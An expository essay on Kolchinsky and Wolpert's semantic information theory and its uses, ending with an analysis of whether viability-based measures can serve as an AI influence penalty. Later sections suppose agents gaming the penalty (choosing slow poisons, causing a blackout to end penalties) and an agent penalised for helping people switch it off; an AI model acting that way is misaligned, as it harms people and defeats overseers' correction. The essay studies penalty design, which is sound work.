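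## Semantic information: the correlations a system needs to survive

A measure that counts attainable goals can give the same score to losing a ventilator and losing a television. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from a single goal, staying in existence, which they think some systems have without anybody assigning it. In their theory, syntactic information is any statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings, and semantic information is the part of that correlation the system needs to stay in existence.

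They test whether a system needs a correlation by intervening to break it, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the system lasts as well as before.

### Scrambling what a system knows

The scientist first divides the world into a system and its environment, such as a bird and the forest around it. The scientist then specifies a joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ over their starting states and picks a timescale $\tau$, such as a year. A viability function $V$ measures how well the system is maintaining its existence at the end of that time.

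Next comes the scrambling. A full scramble keeps the same mix of birds and the same mix of forests but pairs them at random:

$$p(x_0,y_0)\;\longrightarrow\;p(x_0)\,p(y_0).$$

Each bird still has its memories, but they no longer carry any information about the forest it is in. The scientist lets both versions of the world run until time $\tau$ and subtracts one viability from the other. The result is the viability value of information:

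$$\Delta V = V(\text{actual}) - V(\text{scrambled}).$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A hurricane is also about as likely to last the next hour if it is moved to another patch of warm Caribbean sea under cool air. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within the year if it is moved to a forest that doesn't match its memory, so its information has a high value.

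The hurricane is the most instructive of the three because, like the bird, it depends on a constant supply of energy, but it doesn't need to be correlated with the sea beneath it to survive. This result depends on the choice of starting distribution. Scrambling only moves hurricanes to surroundings that the distribution includes, and here those are all warm. If the distribution also included dry land, where hurricanes do not form, scrambling would put some hurricanes there, and the value of the information could be well above zero.

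The value also depends on the timescale. It is close to zero over an hour, because a bird can go that long without its hidden food, and zero over a century, because every bird is dead in both versions. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a timescale between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest human reaction time, and 100 years.

### Meaningful and meaningless bits

A full scramble shows whether a system's information matters but not which part of it does. To find that out, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only some of it. They use a function $\phi$ that sorts the states of the environment into groups, and let the system keep its information about the group while losing any information about which member of the group is the real one:

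$$\hat p^{\,\phi}(x_0\mid y_0) = p(x_0\mid \phi(y_0)).$$

If every state has its own group, nothing changes. If all states are in one group, the result is the full scramble.

Suppose food is equally likely to be north or south of an animal's den, and the clouds form one of eight equally likely patterns. The animal remembers both facts, so it stores 1 bit about the food and 3 bits about the clouds. It has time to go in only one direction. It survives if its memory of the food is right and starves otherwise. Viability here is the probability of survival.

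| What the animal's memory still matches | Information left | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Food and clouds | 4 bits | 1 |
| Food only | 1 bit | 1 |
| Clouds only | 3 bits | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The viability value of the animal's information is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so a full scramble would kill half of a population of such animals.

The information/viability curve gives the best viability the system can have with a given amount $R$ of information left:

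$$\mathcal D(R) = \max_{\phi} V(\hat p^{\,\phi})\quad\text{subject to}\quad I_{\hat p^{\,\phi}}(X_0;Y_0)=R.$$

For this animal, the curve starts at 0.5 with no information, reaches 1 at one bit, and stays at 1 up to four bits. An animal that knows only the three bits about clouds falls below the curve, because it could do better with three bits by keeping the one about food and two about clouds.

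The amount of semantic information, $\mathcal S$, is the smallest amount of information that leaves viability exactly where it was. For this animal, it is 1 bit. Semantic efficiency is the semantic share of the total,

$$\eta = \frac{\mathcal S}{I(X_0;Y_0)} = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25,$$

so three-quarters of what the animal knows has no bearing on its survival.

The theory also assigns each state of the system a semantic content, which is what the state still indicates about the environment once the meaningless correlations are removed. If the animal remembers "food north, fifth cloud pattern," the semantic content is that the food is certainly north and that all eight cloud patterns are equally likely. The content can be ambiguous. For example, an animal that knows of two food stores but has time to visit only one could forget either one without harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such cases as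 having redundant sources of semantic information, each with its own content.

In their worked example, food appears at one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. That knowledge is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which takes 1.37 bits. The semantic efficiency of its knowledge is therefore 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

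The number of semantic bits does not show how much those bits matter to the system, or even whether they help. The next table compares the animal with two others that have the same memory. The second can usually find other food, and the third has a defect that makes it walk away from the place it remembers.

| Animal | Semantic information | Efficiency | Viability value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half die without the food memory | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
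| One in a thousand dies without it | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Walks away from the food | 1 bit | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The third animal always starves, and scrambling its memory would save it half the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case, a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. They see it as a strength of the theory that information can have negative value, because philosophers have long held that anything with meaning must be able to misrepresent the world. Only the viability value distinguishes the three animals. Their bit counts are the same, much as LuValle and colleagues' corrective and inverted controllers transmitted equal amounts of information.

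One bit of information can gain a system far more energy than acquiring the bit requires. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules in one of two places, and a system with time to visit only one. Without the bit that specifies the location, the system misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. Acquiring one bit at room temperature physically requires at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, so the average loss is roughly $10^{26}$ times that minimum. They call the ratio of viability value to information the thermodynamic multiplier. For the agent with five possible food locations, it is about 9.5.

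### Memory and observation

The bird's knowledge of its food stores is stored semantic information: it is already in place at the start, and the scientist scrambles it there and leaves the later dynamics alone. A bacterium following a trail of nutrients has to keep gathering information as it goes. To measure this observed semantic information, the scientist leaves the starting point alone and scrambles what flows in from the environment at each step. The amount flowing in is the transfer entropy,

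$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} I(Y_t;X_{t+1}\mid X_t),$$

which counts what the system's next state reveals about the environment beyond what its current state already shows. The rest of the procedure is the same. Observed semantic information is the least transfer entropy that keeps viability where it was.

Either way, the measure has a direction, even though mutual information is symmetric. A bacterium has semantic information about the nutrient solution it swims in, but the solution has none about the bacterium, because the viability function measures the bacterium's survival, not the solution's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest studying information that flows from the system to its surroundings. For example, the survival of a person with diabetes may depend on a device's measurements of their blood glucose, which it uses to deliver insulin.

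### What counts as staying in existence

All of this depends on the viability function. For the animal it was the chance of survival, but that requires somebody to say which states count as alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a function that would work for any physical system, and chose negative entropy:

$$V = -H(X_\tau) = \sum_{x} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau).$$

Living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states their matter could be in. By one estimate, for every arrangement of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium that would make a living cell, about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ would not. If a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread over too many states for much of it to fall among the living ones. Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival, and a scientist can calculate entropy without listing the living states. Entropy also connects viability with the physics of heat and work.

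Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is viable, though, since a bird frozen solid also has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and also that a system could become a different kind of thing while keeping its entropy low, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They also considered measuring how far a system is from thermal equilibrium, but an open system may not have an equilibrium.

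*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the idea from the value of information to the value of computation, since an agent can survive better with the same information if it works out a better action. It suggests that viability could also reflect the energy an organism spends, or its stock of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus. These viability functions can give conflicting results, as when an animal burns its reserves to escape a predator and so does badly on energy but well on survival.

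### Goals from outside and goals from the past

Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast their theory with two older ways of giving information a meaning. One, common in economics and engineering, assigns the system a goal and treats information as meaningful if it helps achieve that goal. Howard's value of information and rate-distortion theory are examples. Information about tomorrow's share prices would be meaningful to a trader because it would raise the trader's profit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that this approach is useful, but object that the information is meaningful to the scientist who chose the goal, not to the system itself.

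Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that a scientist chooses the viability function too, calling it "exogenously determined by the scientist." They defend it on three grounds. A viability function should apply to anything from a rock to a galaxy, whereas utility functions suit particular situations. Staying in existence is a precondition for nearly every other goal an agent might have over time. And scientists may eventually be able to derive viability from the system's own dynamics, for example from the states it tends to settle into.

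The second point is the strongest, but it supports a narrower claim than the theory's name suggests. A trader must be alive to profit from share prices, but most share prices don't affect whether the trader survives, so the theory would count nearly all of that information as meaningless. It identifies the information a system needs to survive, which is only part of what matters to a person. The third point is still a hope. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), an overview that Kolchinsky co-wrote, already describes viability as "not an externally imposed utility function" but a property that emerges from the dynamics. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 admission, or with the studies the overview covers, in which researchers chose a viability function to suit each model.

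The other rival is teleosemantics, which grounds meaning in natural selection. A frog snaps at small black spots because, in its ancestors' world, small black spots were usually flies, and frogs that ate flies left more offspring. According to teleosemantics, that history is why the spot means "fly" to the frog. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this account applies only to things that have evolved, which leaves out non-living systems and organisms designed in a laboratory. They also object that it makes meaning depend on the past, while they want a theory based only on how a system works now. If someone assembled a perfect copy of the frog from scratch, it would catch flies just as well, but under teleosemantics the spot would mean nothing to it.

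A defender of teleosemantics could answer that the past supplies a standard of error. Suppose a keeper puts the frog in a tank where every small black spot is a lead pellet. A teleosemanticist can say that the spot still means "fly" and that the frog is mistaken. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, the content depends on the starting distribution, so the spot means "pellet" if the scientist describes the tank and "fly" if the scientist describes a pond. They suggest, but leave for future work, using the distribution in which the system's information has the highest viability value. A frog benefits most from noticing black spots where the spots are flies, so this would probably restore the usual meaning without any appeal to history.

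Teleosemantics also deals better with organisms that don't put survival first. Pacific salmon return to the stream where they hatched, spawn there and die. If viability means the salmon's own survival, their memory of the stream has no value at best, yet few kinds of information seem to matter more in a salmon's life. One could measure viability by descendants instead. Biologists already study the fitness value of information, which is how much a cue about the environment can speed up a population's growth. The mathematics resembles that of Kelly's gambler, whose wealth grows faster by exactly the information in a tip. Bartlett and colleagues treat this as a special kind of semantic information. Counting descendants solves the salmon problem, but it also shows how much the measure depends on what the scientist counts as success.

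### A forager with a faulty sensor

Calculating semantic information in full means trying every way of grouping the environment's states. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows extremely fast as states are added, so researchers who apply the theory have to simplify it.

The most thorough application is *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023). A simulated forager moves in a straight line across a square field and burns fuel at a steady rate. When food comes within sensing range, the forager turns towards it and holds that course until it collects something. It dies when it runs out of fuel. Viability is the forager's average lifetime.

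The researchers measured distance in units of the forager's reach for collecting food, and time in units of how long a full tank lasts. The field was 100 units wide and held about 1,000 items of food, each worth a tenth of a tank. The forager could sense food 4 units away and travel 20 units on a full tank. It started with its tank half full.

To scramble its information, they made the sensor inaccurate. At noise level $\eta$, the forager sets off in a random direction within $180\eta$ degrees of the right one. Each detection then gives it

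$$\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}\ \text{bits}$$

about where the food is. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Up to a critical level, noise made almost no difference to how long the forager lived. Beyond it, lifetimes fell sharply. The reason is geometric. A forager that can reach food 1 unit to either side doesn't need to aim perfectly at something 4 units away. It is sure to collect the food as long as

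$$\eta \le \eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R},$$

where $r$ is the forager's reach and $R$ its sensing range. With $r/R = 1/4$, the critical noise level is 0.08, which corresponds to 3.64 bits. The table shows how this works for food at the edge of sensing range. The last column follows from the geometry and assumes that the food is still there when the forager arrives.

| Largest error in direction | Information per detection | Chance of reaching the food |
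|---|---|---|
| 1.8° | 6.64 bits | 100% |
| 14.5° | 3.64 bits | 100% |
| 45° | 2 bits | 32% |
| 90° | 1 bit | 16% |
| 180° | 0 bits | 8% |

Sowinski and colleagues call this critical point the semantic threshold. An extra bit also extends the forager's life the most at this point. The threshold stayed in the same place at six different speeds and under three search patterns: wandering at random, alternating between searching and travelling, and making occasional long dashes.

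The value of the information depends more on the surroundings. A forager with a useless sensor still finds some food by chance, and by the researchers' formula it lives 0.83 times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. If it could move two and a half times as fast on the same fuel, it would find food by chance as quickly as it used it up, and could live almost indefinitely without a working sensor.

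The threshold doesn't quite match Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information, which requires viability to stay exactly the same. Even slight noise makes the forager travel a little farther to each item, though the researchers estimate that a forager at the threshold still lives at least about 96% as long as one with a perfect sensor. Under the strict definition, every bit would be semantic, and the total would be infinite because specifying a direction exactly takes infinitely many bits. The figure of 3.64 bits makes sense only if a small loss of viability is allowed.

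The researchers also tracked only the nearest food item and measured information only at the moment of detection. They tested one kind of noise instead of every possible grouping. These choices are reasonable for a forager that only decides which way to turn, but they mean that someone had worked out which correlations might matter before calculating anything.

### A bacterium that can count to nine

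In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) considered the forager too simple because it always knows exactly where the nearest food is unless someone adds noise. Real bacteria sense only the nutrient concentration around them. They keep swimming straight while it is steady or rising, and tumble in a random direction when it falls.

Their simulated bacterium lives on a ten-by-ten grid with a moving source of nutrients. The bacterium can count up to nine nutrients in its own cell and the eight around it. It loses a twentieth of its full weight at each step, gains a fifth whenever it eats, and dies when its weight reaches zero. Viability is the share of simulations in which the bacterium is still alive. To scramble its information, the researchers limited how high it could count. They also allowed a 10% loss of viability, which avoids the problem of infinite precision.

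When the source released one nutrient per step, a bacterium that could count to three did almost as well after 200 steps as one that could count to nine. When the source released two or three, the bacterium had to count to four. A richer environment requires a better sensor because, where nutrients are plentiful, a bacterium that can't count past three is often at its limit and can't tell whether conditions are improving.

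With scarce food, survival rose roughly in proportion to the transfer entropy. With more food, extra information stopped helping beyond a certain point, as it did for the forager. To keep the calculation manageable, Brand and colleagues treated each arrangement of nutrients as a blend of cases with a single nutrient, so their figures in bits are approximate. The finding about counting is more secure because it comes directly from how many bacteria survived.

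### A planet of daisies

The theory can also apply to a whole biosphere. Daisy World, which Watson and Lovelock introduced in 1983, is an imaginary planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it. As its star brightens, white daisies gradually replace black ones, which keeps the temperature in a range where daisies can live. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) adds random flickering to the star. The two kinds of daisy are the system, and the star's brightness and the planet's temperature are the environment. Viability is the average share of the habitable land that daisies cover.

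Their results fell into two main clusters. In one, daisies covered much of the land and shared a lot of information with their environment, and in the other, both coverage and shared information were low. Viability rose steeply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5. The researchers suggest that a biosphere might need the higher amount to get started and the lower amount to keep going. They warn that the exact numbers depend on how they divided the data into bins.

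But they left out the scrambling, because trying every intervention would have taken too much computing. Without it, their results can't show whether daisies thrive because they share information with their environment, or share information because they are thriving and so control the temperature. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because on a planet where all the daisies have died, the number of daisies never varies and so can't carry information about anything. Sowinski and colleagues say they are not asserting a strict semantic threshold. The 2025 overview is less careful and lists Daisy World among the systems in which researchers have identified thresholds like the forager's.

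### Cells with a job to do

Medical researchers have applied the theory to systems that somebody designed for a purpose. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, modelled drug particles travelling from a release point to a cancer cell. The system is the cancer cell, and viability is its health, which falls as it absorbs more of the drug:

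$$V = \frac{1}{1+(C/C_{\text{th}})^{10}},$$

where $C$ is the amount absorbed and $C_{\text{th}}$ the amount that halves viability. Here the aim is to make viability as low as possible. The researchers measured information by channel capacity, and their channel is the Z-channel again, the same kind as the button that works only half the time.

They raised the release rate from 1,000 to 4,000 particles a second. By 2,909, the cell's viability was within 0.01 of its lowest value, and the capacity was 2.135 bits a second. They call that capacity the semantic information and treat anything beyond it as meaningless, because a higher dose barely lowers viability further.

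This may help find the smallest effective dose, but it differs greatly from the original theory, in which scrambling is supposed to break a correlation and leave everything else alone. Raising the dose increases the channel's capacity, but it also puts more poison into the cell, which kills it. The 2.135 bits a second are a dose expressed in units of information. The goal also comes from outside the cell, since the doctor wants the cell to die.

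Synthetic cells, tiny capsules that chemists assemble from molecules such as lipids, proteins and DNA, raise the same question about whose goal it is. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, describes a simulated one that detects a chemical signal from cancer cells and responds by making a toxin. The simulated cell shared 2.32 bits of information with its environment, of which 1.92 were semantic, giving an efficiency of 0.83. These numbers match a signal with five equally likely levels, two of which the cell could confuse without doing its job any worse. In the original scenario, the cell travels along a blood vessel, but the calculation left out space and replaced the full chemistry with a few simple rules.

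Viability in this model means success in making the toxin. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* explains that synthetic cells are not yet alive, so researchers have adapted the theory to measure how well they complete a set task. The adapted theory therefore returns to the first of the approaches that Kolchinsky and Wolpert rejected, in which a scientist supplies the goal. Stano acknowledges this, writing that the signals such a cell responds to have a meaning for its designer. For the signals to have a meaning for the cell itself, the cell would have to maintain itself, which chemists can't yet make it do.

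The overview by Bartlett and colleagues proposes an experiment in which no designer would have to set a task. Simple molecules that copy themselves would grow in a flow reactor under light that switches between weak green and strong orange, each of which favours different molecules. The mix of molecules would therefore depend on the recent light. If the light tends to stay the same from one period to the next, the mix also carries information about the coming light, and the theory predicts that the population will grow faster in proportion to that information.

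## Whether semantic information repairs an influence penalty

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory measures how much a system's information helps it continue to exist, but an influence penalty has to measure how an agent's actions affect others. A robot bolted to the floor of the grid's control room can cut power to a million homes. The robot would continue to exist even if everything it knows about the grid were scrambled, so that information has no viability value.

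To use the theory in a penalty, a designer has to reverse it and ask how much other people's survival depends on what the agent does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's insulin device example comes close, but they would still judge the information by the survival of the patient who sends it.

### Cutting the link from actions to people

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe a way to scramble a causal link in this direction. They treat a cause and its effect as two devices joined by a wire, then cut the wire and feed the loose end an independent copy of the cause that takes each value as often as the original did. They count the link as stronger the more the cut changes.

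Let $V_i$ be the viability of affected system $i$ with the link from the agent's actions intact, and $\hat V_i$ its viability with the link cut. The reversed theory then gives the agent the reward

$$R' = R - \beta\sum_i w_i\,\max\big(0,\;\hat V_i - V_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ sets how much system $i$ counts. Suppose that 1,000 of the million homes contain someone on a ventilator who will die if the power fails. A household's viability is the probability that everyone in it is still alive a month later, and every household has a weight of 1.

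With the cut that Janzing and colleagues use, the button and the lamp both score zero. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, an average of 500 people die. With the link cut, the homes respond to a different coin, and the average is still 500. If the agent always presses, all 1,000 people die, but the penalty is still zero because the agent's independent copy always presses too.

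This cut measures how well an action is matched to its circumstances. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that elderly people request more often than others do, even though it often fails in them. Cutting the link from the decision to the injection means handing out the same number of doses at random. Comparing the two allocations shows how much it matters who gets the doses.

The button works the same way. Suppose the ventilators have a backup supply that is down half the time. An agent that presses exactly when the backup is down kills 500 people on average, while random presses at the same rate would kill 250, so the penalty is the difference, 250. An agent that presses whenever it likes, without checking the backup, incurs no penalty.

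A designer could instead feed the cut link noise by choosing at random among all the available actions, regardless of the agent's habits. Or the designer could feed it nothing, which compares the agent with one that does not act. The table gives the penalty in lives when there is no backup supply.

| What the agent does | Random action on the cut link | No action on the cut link |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a lamp | 0 | 0 |
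| Cuts the power, with two actions available | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cuts the power, with 99 harmless actions also available | 990 | 1,000 |
| Cuts the power, when 99 of its 100 actions would do so | 10 | 1,000 |
| Restores the power after a storm | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's behaviour is compared with random noise, the penalty depends on how engineers divide behaviour into actions, and an agent surrounded by dangerous buttons receives only a small penalty. Comparing with no action avoids both problems. It penalises the button more than the lamp and treats restoring power as harmless. It also distinguishes a ventilator from a television, which a count of attainable goals may not do.

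But with nothing on the cut link, the designer is no longer scrambling anything. The formula is then an ordinary impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline, and the theory's contribution is to suggest comparing viability. Whether this is a good choice depends on how well viability works as a measure when an agent has a reason to exploit it.

### A siren and a bag of crisps

The reversed penalty depends on the change in viability, not on the amount of semantic information, which is still measured in bits. Suppose an AI sounds a siren when a flood is coming, and everyone leaves the city in time. If floods come in half of all seasons, the siren carries one bit each season, and the city needs all of it. Another AI tells an office worker which of two vending machines still has crisps, which is also one bit.

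The crisps may raise the worker's chance of surviving the month by only one in a trillion. That is enough to make the whole bit semantic under the strict definition, because scrambling it would change viability. The comparison gets worse as floods become rarer. If a flood comes on one day in 10,000, the siren carries about 0.0015 bits a day, and the message about crisps carries nearly 700 times as much.

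The best reply is that Kolchinsky and Wolpert already report the right number, the viability value of information, alongside the bits. For the siren, that value is the survival of a city's population. A researcher can also ignore small losses of viability, as Brand and colleagues did with their bacterium, and the bit about crisps then no longer counts. But someone has to decide which losses are small, and the 10% that Brand and colleagues allowed would be 100,000 people in a city of a million.

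### Whose survival counts

Because every physical system has a viability in this theory, the penalty needs a weight for everything the agent might affect, including the agent itself.

If the penalty counts the agent's own viability, the agent loses reward by helping people switch it off, because it would have lasted longer had it done nothing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drive of their own to survive. They produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, whereas an organism constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. If that is right, counting the agent's viability would give it the drive to survive that language models lack.

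According to *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), Man and Damasio argued in 2019 that machines that must keep a "virtual body" within a viable range would gain a vulnerability like that of living things, and perhaps empathy. Empathy would be welcome, but such machines would also be motivated to preserve themselves, which is one of the motives a power penalty should weaken.

It is easy to leave the agent off the list of systems whose viability counts, but harder to decide what belongs on it. A hospital robot that disinfects a ward kills billions of bacteria, each of which uses information to stay alive. If every system's viability had equal weight, the robot would be penalized more for cleaning the ward than for killing every patient in it. In the drug-delivery model of Lekić and colleagues, a cancer cell loses viability, as the doctor intends.

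Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that scientists might one day identify agents automatically by searching for systems with a lot of semantic information. A designer could then protect those systems. This would exclude rocks but include the bacteria, and it might exclude a patient in a coma, who acts on almost no information about the ward.

A simpler answer is to give every person a weight of 1 and everything else 0. Most people would accept that as a start, even if they wanted to add animals later. But it doesn't resolve conflicts between people. If an AI moves a scarce ventilator from one patient to another with a better chance of survival, the formula counts the first patient's loss but not the second's gain. If the designer also counts gains, an agent can offset a killing with a rescue.

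### Cold bodies and golden relatives

All these examples used survival as the viability function, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves chose low entropy. If the model records only whether the city is lit or dark, low entropy brings the original problem back. The city's entropy is zero when the agent is certain to press, because the city is then certain to be dark, and one bit when the agent acts at random and leaves it equally likely to be lit or dark. Compared with acting at random, cutting the power therefore raises the city's viability by one bit, and switching off a lamp raises the lamp's viability by the same amount. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged, just as it leaves channel capacity unchanged.

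Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer this by adding the internal entropy of each state when the states in a model stand for large collections of physical arrangements. In their example with five possible food locations, an agent that starves enters a "death" state with high internal entropy, so scrambling its knowledge reduces its viability by 22.1 bits. The internal entropies attach a number to each outcome, much as a designer's weights do, so relabelling now changes the score.

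But these numbers come from physics, and physical disorder is a poor guide to how well someone is doing. In the day after death, before much decay, a body cools from 37°C to room temperature. By standard thermodynamics, this lowers a 70-kilogram body's entropy by about $10^{27}$ bits, so the person's score rises after death.

Distance from thermal equilibrium, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert also considered, gives the right result in this case, because a cooling body approaches equilibrium with the room. But where that distance is defined, it measures how much useful work one could extract from the system, so it ranks a car's full petrol tank above the driver.

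Heylighen retells the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost the people he loved. AI researchers use the story to show what happens when a stated goal leaves something out. A penalty on lost negative entropy would not have stopped Midas, because a gold statue is orderly and lasts for centuries.

Survival itself is a better measure, but people value much more than survival. If every ventilator had a good battery, the agent could cut power to a million homes for a week without shortening anyone's life, and a penalty based on survival would be zero.

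Nobody can infer what people want now from the need to survive, even if everything people value goes back to survival, as a defender might argue. Heylighen's account of evolution supports the defender's premise but also explains the difficulty. Living things have to maintain themselves, and good and bad originate in whatever helps or threatens that. But natural selection equipped animals with stand-ins for survival, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. People act on these stand-ins, which are numerous, often conflict and have no agreed weights. Someone who buys a product may care about its price, safety, beauty and effect on the environment, but cannot say whether safety matters three times as much as beauty or one and a half times.

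### Choosing a better viability function

A designer can replace low entropy with a measure closer to what people care about. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime as the viability function for their forager and report that their results hold for other variants of the function. They call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system's own dynamics. That is reasonable for a forager that burns fuel until it runs out, although the researchers still decided that an empty tank meant death and that a longer life was better.

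Expected lifetime is a less suitable measure for people. Heylighen asks whether an AI that must avoid harm should refuse to tell someone where to get junk food. Under a penalty on lost lifetime, the AI would have to refuse, or at least incur a penalty for each hamburger.

Another option is the probability that a system stays within a set of acceptable states. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for the idea that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits. For a household, the acceptable states might be those in which the home is lit and heated, there is food and nobody is ill. The blackout now counts even if nobody dies, but only because the designer included light among the requirements.

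Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to goals assigned from outside has little force against an influence penalty, because the designer of an AI is supposed to protect what people value and can ask them what that is. But the designer can then no longer hope to avoid listing what people value. Heylighen argues that such a list can never be complete, because the variables interact and produce more outcomes than any computer could evaluate.

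A penalty can be useful without being complete. Survival, warmth and food are easier to agree on than a full account of human values, and a penalty that covered only those would still heavily penalize the blackout. This is the strongest argument for borrowing the idea of viability, because it would give the designer a short list of things that nearly everyone needs, whatever else they want.

### Where to draw the line, and when to look

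The answer also depends on the boundary around each system. If every person is a separate system, the blackout kills 1,000 of them. But the theory also permits a boundary around the whole city, which survives the 1,000 deaths, so the penalty may be zero.

Moving a boundary can even reverse a result. LuValle and colleagues used a score to compare how much a region in their cellular automata influences its surroundings with how much the surroundings influence the region. For one pair of rules, the score was −0.438 when the region was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was twenty. They point out that widening the region also changed which cells followed which rule, so the boundary may not be the only cause.

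The result also depends on the timescale. The measured loss from the blackout may be zero in the first hour, while the ventilators run on batteries, then 1,000 lives after a month and zero after 150 years. A scientist studying birds can simply pick a sensible timescale. But an agent under a penalty has a reason to exploit the choice, for example by preferring a slow poison to a fast one if the designer looks only a month ahead.

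The starting distribution also matters. A power cut does far less harm on a mild day than during a heatwave, so the average depends on how many of each kind of day the designer includes.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's remedy is to make whichever choices give the information its highest value. A penalty would likewise use whichever choices show the largest loss. This works fairly well for the time horizon. A designer who checks every horizon from an hour to a century will catch both poisons, if the agent's model can predict that far ahead. It works badly for the starting distribution. Almost any act is lethal in some circumstances, so a robot that opened a window would be penalized as if a child were leaning on it.

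### The button nobody presses

An agent that stands at the button and never presses it does no harm, and the reversed penalty is zero. But the original reason for penalising power was to keep agents out of such positions, as with the cleaning robot and its bucket of water.

Janzing and colleagues faced the same choice between actual and potential influence, and they prefer mutual information to channel capacity because sparse data make the effects of rare values hard to estimate. A safety engineer has the opposite priority, because rare actions are the main concern.

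Averages can hide an agent's influence even when the agent acts. LuValle and colleagues give an example in which two random inputs jointly determine an outcome, but neither alone carries any information about it. Suppose two AI agents each control a switch, and the city loses power whenever the switches are in opposite positions. If both agents set their switches at random, the chance of a blackout is one half whichever position either agent chooses. Each agent's penalty is zero, although an average of 500 people die.

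The natural remedy is to look at the worst thing the agent could do:

$$\max_a\; \sum_i w_i\,\max\big(0,\;V_i(\varnothing)-V_i(a)\big),$$

where $V_i(\varnothing)$ is the viability of system $i$ if the agent does nothing and $V_i(a)$ its viability after action $a$. The button scores 1,000 whether or not the agent ever presses it, and the lamp scores zero. This is the worst expected harm that a designer could already calculate from weights on outcomes, with lost viability as the weight. It contains no information measure at all.

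It also inherits two earlier problems. One is that the designer needs a model of what would happen if the agent pressed the button. Janzing and colleagues note that observation alone cannot reveal the effects of causes that never occur, so the designer can't build this model from the logs of a well-behaved agent.

The other problem is that an agent penalized at every step for being able to cause a blackout can end the penalty by causing one. Penalizing the agent only when it gains an option, for example when it enters the control room, would remove this incentive.

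### Causal leverage density

Another way to avoid the arguments about viability is to drop viability from the measure. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) keeps the scrambling but measures only how much it changes the future. This suits a theory of influence, because information can change the world without affecting whether its owner survives.

Bartlett's example is the Buddha. Suppose something had scrambled his early inspirations, and he had lived an ordinary life as a prince, equally long and with as many descendants. His viability would have been the same, but the world 2,500 years later would look very different. A measure based on his survival would assign no meaning to his teachings.

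The method has three steps. The scientist runs the system forward from its actual state for a time $\tau$ and records the distribution $p$ of where it ends up. Then the scientist scrambles some of the information in the starting state and runs the system forward again, which gives a second distribution $\hat p$. The causal leverage density is the difference between the two distributions divided by $\Omega$, the number of bits scrambled:

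$$\chi = \frac{D_{JS}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}{\Omega}.$$

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+\hat p)$:

$$D_{JS}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \frac12\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \frac12\sum_x \hat p(x)\log_2\frac{\hat p(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and one bit, its maximum, if they have no outcome in common. Like mutual information, it treats outcomes only as labels, so renaming them doesn't change its value.

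Suppose the agent has pressed the button, and the scientist scrambles that one bit by replacing the press with a coin toss. Without the scramble, the city is certainly dark. With it, the city is dark or lit with equal probability. The average distribution gives darkness a probability of 3/4, and

$$\chi = \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac43 + \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\log_2 2\Big) \approx 0.31.$$

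A lamp switch also gets 0.31, because only the names of the outcomes differ.

Bartlett points out that the density has no upper bound. But the divergence cannot exceed one bit, so a very high density can come only from a very small number of scrambled bits, never from large consequences. If the scientist replaces each scrambled bit with a coin toss, the density is at most 0.31 for one bit, 0.27 for two and 0.10 for ten, so the lamp switch already has the highest possible score.

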